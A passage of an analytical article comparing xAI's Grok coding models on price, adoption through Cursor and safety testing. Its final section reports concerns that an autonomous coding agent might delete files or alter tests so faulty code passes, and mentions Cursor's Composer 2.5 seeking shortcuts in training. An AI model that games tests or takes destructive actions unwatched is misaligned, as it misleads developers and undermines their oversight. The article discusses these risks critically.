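A programmer could make more than four attempts with Grok 4.7 for the price of one with Fable 5.2, if each attempt used the same number of tokens. Caching would narrow the difference. OpenAI charged $1 per million tokens for cached input to GPT-6 Astra, 90% less than its usual input price. Grok 4.6's cached price was 50 cents, so Astra cost twice as much as Grok 4.6 for cached input, compared with five times as much for uncached input.

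Grok was also not unusually cheap among less expensive models. Artificial Analysis calculated a median input price of $2 for Grok 4.6's price class, the same as xAI charged. Grok 4.6's output price of $6 was below the median of $10. The class had a median score of 43, while Grok 4.7 scored 35 at the same list prices as its predecessor. Some very expensive models in the class raise the median, but customers looking for a bargain had plenty of other choices.

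In July, Grok was a good choice for both routine programming that a computer could check and difficult work. In December, it was probably good value for the routine programming but poor value for the difficult work.

It is harder to measure how many programmers use Grok. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor brought xAI more than a million daily users, and xAI had offered Grok 4.5 on all of Cursor's plans since the day the model launched. But Cursor's users can choose Claude or GPT instead, so neither the number of users nor Cursor's revenue measures Grok's share. The most useful figure would be the proportion of requests in the editor that go to Grok, which xAI is best placed to count.

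Musk's decisions suggest that demand for competitors' models remained strong. In October he confirmed that Grok Bot, xAI's set of digital colleagues, would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some requests (Miranda, 2026, *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*). In December xAI made a deal to keep OpenAI's models in its editor. SpaceX was renting large amounts of computing power to Anthropic and Google, partly because fewer people used Grok.

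Even a model that ties for first place on a test needs time to win customers. Companies have to approve a new supplier, and their security teams had good reason to hesitate after xAI's terminal tool uploaded whole codebases in July. Developers also had to keep up with quick changes to xAI's models. When xAI ended access to Grok Build 0.1, a coding model with the same name as the terminal tool, on 19 November, programs that relied on it had to switch immediately.

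Grok had almost certainly not caught up in use by December. But xAI had a much better chance of catching up than it had in June, because it now owned an editor that programmers already liked.

### Safety testing

Forkast complained in August that Grok 4.6 was the second xAI release in a row to come without a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model, how it tested the model and what risks it found. xAI did publish a card for Grok 4.5, so either the card came out after the model or Forkast missed it.

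Forkast was most concerned about what Grok does when it works autonomously. A coding agent can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it can delete files or change a test so that faulty code passes. A developer who leaves the agent running for hours needs to know how often it does such things and under what conditions. The concern is reasonable, especially since Cursor had found its own Composer 2.5 looking for shortcuts during training.

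xAI reported record results for Grok 4.7 on two safety tests, LatchBio and HackerBench, and said it had added new safeguards. Deutscher explains that these tests measure how well a model blocks malicious requests about biology and cybersecurity. This matters more as models get better at programming, because people can use the same skill to find security holes to fix or to exploit.

But both tests concern people who try to misuse Grok. Neither addresses Forkast's question of how the agent behaves when an honest programmer gives it an ordinary task and stops watching.
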